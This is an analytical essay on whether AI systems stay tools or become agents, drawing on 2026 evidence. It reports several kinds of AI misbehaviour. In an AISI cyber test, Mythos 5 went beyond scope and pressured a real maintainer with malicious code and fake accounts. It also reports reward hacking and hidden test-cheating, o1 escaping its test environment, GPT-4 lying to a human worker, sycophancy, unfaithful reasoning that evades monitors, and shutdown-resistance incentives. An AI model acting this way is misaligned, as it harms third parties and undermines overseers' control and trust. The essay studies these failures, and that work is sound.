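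In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (May 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak separated intelligence from agency and compared a language model to a forklift, which supplies strength for whatever its driver wants to lift. In a comment he estimated that 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5, the model in the first version of ChatGPT, had gone into training it to predict the next piece of text. He described what turned it into a chatbot as only a light "adapter" on top. He reasoned that a developer can run trillions of training steps on stored text, but not if the system has to act and wait for a reward each time.

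Barak expected companies to build useful agents by adding layers to a predictor. One reader replied that the ease of doing so was the problem. AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the steps it generates, was already available, and competition would push others to do the same. AutoGPT was close to Tallinn's "master" loop, and it made connecting a planner to the world easy and tempting, which Karnofsky had not expected in 2011.

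### Agents at work in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of tasks that AI agents can complete alone. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which it succeeds about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) put the time horizon on software tasks at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough.

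In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and had treated 40 hours as near the top of the plausible range.

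Time horizons don't measure how long companies leave agents unattended, and a 50% success rate is too low for much paid work. OpenAI has published evidence about its own use of agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers used coding agents all day, often several at once. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026), OpenAI's research staff ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. That figure counts all the time agents ran, including any in which they achieved nothing.

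Later results from OpenAI were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. Although agents can sometimes do several days' work, they still fail more than half of these shorter research tasks, so somebody has to check their work.

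People have kept control of the larger choices. At OpenAI they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that in October AI was automating some parts of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, while people remained involved and the work as a whole had not sped up significantly. A month later the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article used the term for AI that helps scientists design and train its successors, so his remark does not imply that the scientists had stepped back.

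A person can direct a programming task by telling an agent what to do and reading the result, while the agent edits files and runs tests in between. The continued role of people therefore doesn't necessarily support Karnofsky's view, since his tool would stop before the first edit. The division of labour in these labs is closer to that of the theorem-provers Yudkowsky described as an exception in 2012, where a person chooses the direction and the machine carries out the steps.

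People stay involved where their judgment still adds enough to justify involving them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing what to research next. If that is the obstacle, people still steer AI more because agents cannot yet do this work than because anyone decided to keep AI as a tool.

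Commercial motives also favor agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes the labs' work on agents to business sense and user demand. Yudkowsky and Soares have an obvious stake in this debate, but researchers' spending supports their explanation. Udinmwen reported bills for coding agents of up to $23,000 a day. Most of this evidence comes from programming and AI research inside the companies that make the models, so it does not establish how far hospitals or government offices have moved from asking AI for advice to delegating work to it.

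### How the 2023 claims have held up

Kokotajlo's five years end in April 2028, but his test is already close to settled. He would count himself wrong only if all of his conditions held, and one has failed because agents now take long series of actions without a person approving each one. The result no longer depends on whether agents can keep learning while in use. However, his test was easy to pass because it checks only whether capable agents exist. He had also claimed that they would be the kind the Institute feared, which depends on how they behave.

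Barak's claim has held up in part. Developers still start with a predictor and turn it into an agent, which fits his picture and also Gwern's remark about learning from scratch. But his figure of 99.9 per cent described a chatbot from 2023, and a training stage's share of computation is a poor measure of what it contributes. AlphaGo learned a great deal from human games before it played itself, but self-play took it from professional to superhuman level. If reinforcement learning has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, it is now much more than a light adapter.

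Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could answer questions without acting, and anyone can still use a language model that way. But his 2012 picture of what developers would build by default fits the chatbots of early 2023 better than the coding agents of 2026. Yudkowsky and Gwern better predicted the move toward agents because they considered the disadvantages of keeping a human in the process.

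## Do the problems Yudkowsky described appear in language models?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both pictured programmers writing a utility function and a procedure for searching through plans. Developers of language models write neither. They start with a neural network that produces gibberish and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. They then adjust it further so that its work scores well on people's ratings and automatic checks. A badly chosen score now distorts the model during this training, before anyone uses it. The finished model's code contains no statement of its purpose, and developers cannot look up what training has made it favour. They can still choose whether to connect it to the internet or only let it print text, so Karnofsky's switch between acting and reporting still exists, but it only controls what the model's output is connected to.

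### Filling a cauldron

In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used as an example the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and cannot stop it from flooding the room. He imagined the broom running a program much like Karnofsky's outline. The program scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and looks for the action with the highest expected score.

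The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. It also gives the broom no reason to stop. If one careful trip makes it 99.9 per cent certain that the cauldron is full, another bucket raises that probability slightly, and the extra water doesn't lower the score. The broom also has a reason to resist being switched off, because a stopped broom is less likely to fill the cauldron. Soares wanted an off switch that operators could always use, that the program had no incentive to control, and that the program would avoid breaking by accident. MIRI had found no way to build a switch with all three properties.

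In 2023 one participant in the debate argued that language models had made this picture look wrong. A chatbot controlling a robot and asked to fill the cauldron would very probably do so without flooding the room, and would stop if asked, because chatbots already handled most written requests that way. If it were so hard to get a generally intelligent system to pursue a common-sense goal, GPT-4 should have followed many instructions with absurd literalness, and mostly it did not. Another reader thought this was because imitating human writing had taught the model that "fill the cauldron" means to fill it well enough and then stop.

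This counts heavily against one part of Yudkowsky's case. He had listed understanding the user among the components Karnofsky left unexplained, and developers achieved much of that understanding by training models on text. It is less relevant to Soares's broom example, which was about a program that pushes a score as high as it can, because a chatbot is not built that way. In the 2023 argument, deception and the pursuit of power were still accepted as real concerns.

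### Knowing and caring

MIRI's defenders already had a reply in Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, argued that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand its makers' wishes but might still not act on them, because its goals would be set by how they built it, before it could understand those wishes. Telling it to do what people mean would help only if someone had already built it to act on what people mean. Critics objected that Bensinger had assumed an AI that follows a hand-written utility function too exactly. They added that language models usually carry out instructions as well as understand them.

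In a July 2026 security test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test ran with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organizations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

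Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with a simulated internet. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the code and edited its summary, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they then asked it about the maintainer, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, after about four edits, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they instead let it carry on, it still attacked in every run after 16 edits. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

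Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between what the models said and what they did in just three models.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while no other model exceeded 8 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. Anthropic's later models almost never attacked, but they suspected an alignment test much more often, so their good behaviour may not carry over to real work.

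Bensinger's distinction describes these results well, because the model gave the correct judgment when asked but did not act on it. His explanation fits less well, since nobody gave Mythos 5 a goal that it then maximized literally. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the information about its training that they needed to check.

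The result gives some support to each side of the argument about tools. A person who had used Mythos 5 as Karnofsky proposed, asking it about each step before taking it, would often have got the right warning. But when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every model gave some bad arguments that the maintainer was part of the exercise. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that would let the attack continue. A model's advice partway through a task can evidently be biased towards finishing it.

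### Flattery and false explanations

Yudkowsky expected designers to start scoring answers by their effect on the reader, which would produce answers that please or persuade. Developers now routinely score answers this way when they train models on people's ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that was limiting flattery. In trials, users had seemed to like the update.

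*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers about personal conflicts left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings, but a developer who did so would be rewarding flattery. This flattery is the clearest modern counterpart to any of the failures Yudkowsky described in 2012. It doesn't require the model to have a lasting goal, and it occurs in a chatbot that only answers questions.

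A model can also give a true answer and a false account of how it got there. Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which looks like the readable display Karnofsky wanted. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether this reasoning mentions what determined the answer. They asked multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

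In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the task sets they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent.

These models date from early 2025, but the AISI results support the same conclusion. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In a separate incident at Anthropic, an automated monitor that reviews records after the fact would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look justified. Written reasoning is still useful, and Järviniemi and colleagues considered it crucial to understanding the incident. It gives reviewers evidence about a model, but that is less than Karnofsky assumed when he described a tool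 that summarizes its own calculation.

### Planning inside a predictor

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that a language model can plan ahead, even though it produces one piece of text at a time. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and examined the network's internal activity as it continued. Before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" became active, and the line it then wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though this no longer rhymed.

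The model had therefore chosen a later word first and then picked the words leading up to it, although nobody had programmed it to do so. This gives some support to Tallinn's complaint that Karnofsky's forecasting function hid the hard problems, because training a network to predict text can produce planning as a by-product.

The model's plan for the poem was far from a lasting goal, which would have to persist across different tasks and lead the model to work around obstacles. The plan came from the first line of the poem and had no use after the second. When the researchers replaced the target word, the model wrote towards the new one and did nothing to defend the original plan. A route planner also works backwards from a destination, and Karnofsky never denied that tools could do that.

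### Does long work require wanting?

Soares thinks AI systems move from local plans to something like goals as they become more capable. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he argued that AI's weakness at long tasks and its apparent lack of desires were more or less the same fact. A long project keeps running into surprises, so whatever completes it has to keep finding new ways to reach the same end. Soares used "wanting" to describe this pattern of behaviour and made no claim about feelings.

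Critics answer that the persistence may belong to a larger system, in which a simple loop like Tallinn's gives a predictor its goal. If the goal is replaced, the same predictor can be used for the new one. Others expect training to give an agent good working habits, so that a programming agent writes software without searching all possible actions for those most likely to result in finished software. Critics also complain that nobody has a measure of how "tool-like" a system is, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against Soares.

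That last complaint is fair. If wanting just means getting past obstacles, then anything that finishes a long, obstructed task wants something by definition, and the claim predicts very little. It is more useful to ask whether the persistence continues after someone has told the system to stop, or spreads beyond the job it was given. The AISI study offers some evidence on both. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 found that it could neither send email nor get past the check for creating an account, and wrote that its plan was dead unless the project happened to publish a new release. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack, they usually cited a practical barrier, and cited harm or scope less often. This is wanting in Soares's sense, and it had spread well outside the assigned target. But the aim was still to finish the assigned task, and an explicit prohibition stopped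 the attack in 22 of 25 runs. A system with a fixed goal of its own would not be expected to behave this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares addressed the question "Aren't AIs just tools?" in 2025 on If Anyone Builds It. They mainly reply that developers grow AIs rather than craft them, so wishing for a docile tool does not produce one. Training rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating that goes unnoticed. They cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected results directly and, according to users, sometimes hid this in other files. They also cite OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test, and GPT-4, which told a human worker it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA. They expect more such behavior as developers train models on harder and longer tasks.

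The examples show that an AI can do things its makers did not ask for. They are weaker support for the claim that AIs become more driven as they become more effective, because an AI can learn to cheat on tests just by being rewarded for it. The AISI figures are mixed on this point. The rate of attempted attacks rose from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Anthropic's models fell almost to zero after Mythos 5, but the researchers could not tell whether the later models were better aligned or better at recognising tests.

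### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts much of this diagnosis but draws a conclusion closer to Karnofsky's. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a predictor with no goals of its own, which he calls Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two current training methods, which their design tries to avoid. Training a model to imitate human writing may teach it human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for how people react to its answers teaches it to influence them.

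They would first relabel the training text. An article stating that a drug works enters the data as "this author wrote that the drug works", which is true whether or not the drug works. "The drug works" becomes a hypothesis that might explain why the author wrote the sentence. The predictor learns to assign probabilities to such hypotheses, so a person can ask it what is true and not only what people tend to say. A second component, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements. The predictor estimates how probable each one is, and those estimates are used to produce the answer.

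Training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. If the system needs to act, separate code that people can inspect takes the action. A guardrail first uses the predictor to estimate how likely a given harm is, and if the risk is too high, the system gives no answer.

The safety proof rests on a short inequality:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. For example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured the real values, so the reassurance depends on Bengio and colleagues' arguments that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is modest because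 nothing in training rewards such coordination.

Of the problems raised in the 2012 debate, the design deals best with manipulation. It removes the reward for affecting the reader, which was the source of Yudkowsky's most persuasive examples. Oracles that are rewarded only for unread forecasts achieve the same thing, but they have to hide some answers and this design does not. It also partly addresses the problem of honest explanation, since the Explainer's statements have to contribute to the prediction and cannot simply be written afterwards. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might have beliefs it cannot express in words.

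It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's objection about side effects. The guardrail estimates the probability of specific harms, so somebody has to decide which harms to ask about, and a plan that erased everyone's music would pass if nobody had thought to ask about music. The proof also doesn't cover Tallinn's loop, although LawZero is now working on agents built on the predictor.

So far the results are mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what relabelling text must achieve but do not provide a method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the team has proposed experiments to test the proof's assumptions. LawZero has also published experiments in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one such disturbance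 during training, so a model might be able to recognize that it is being trained. That would be a problem for anyone judging a model by how it behaves in tests.

LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, but Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products only in 2027. LawZero first plans to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and block actions that look too risky. Critics doubt that the method will be as sound in practice as in theory. They also worry that it will arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.
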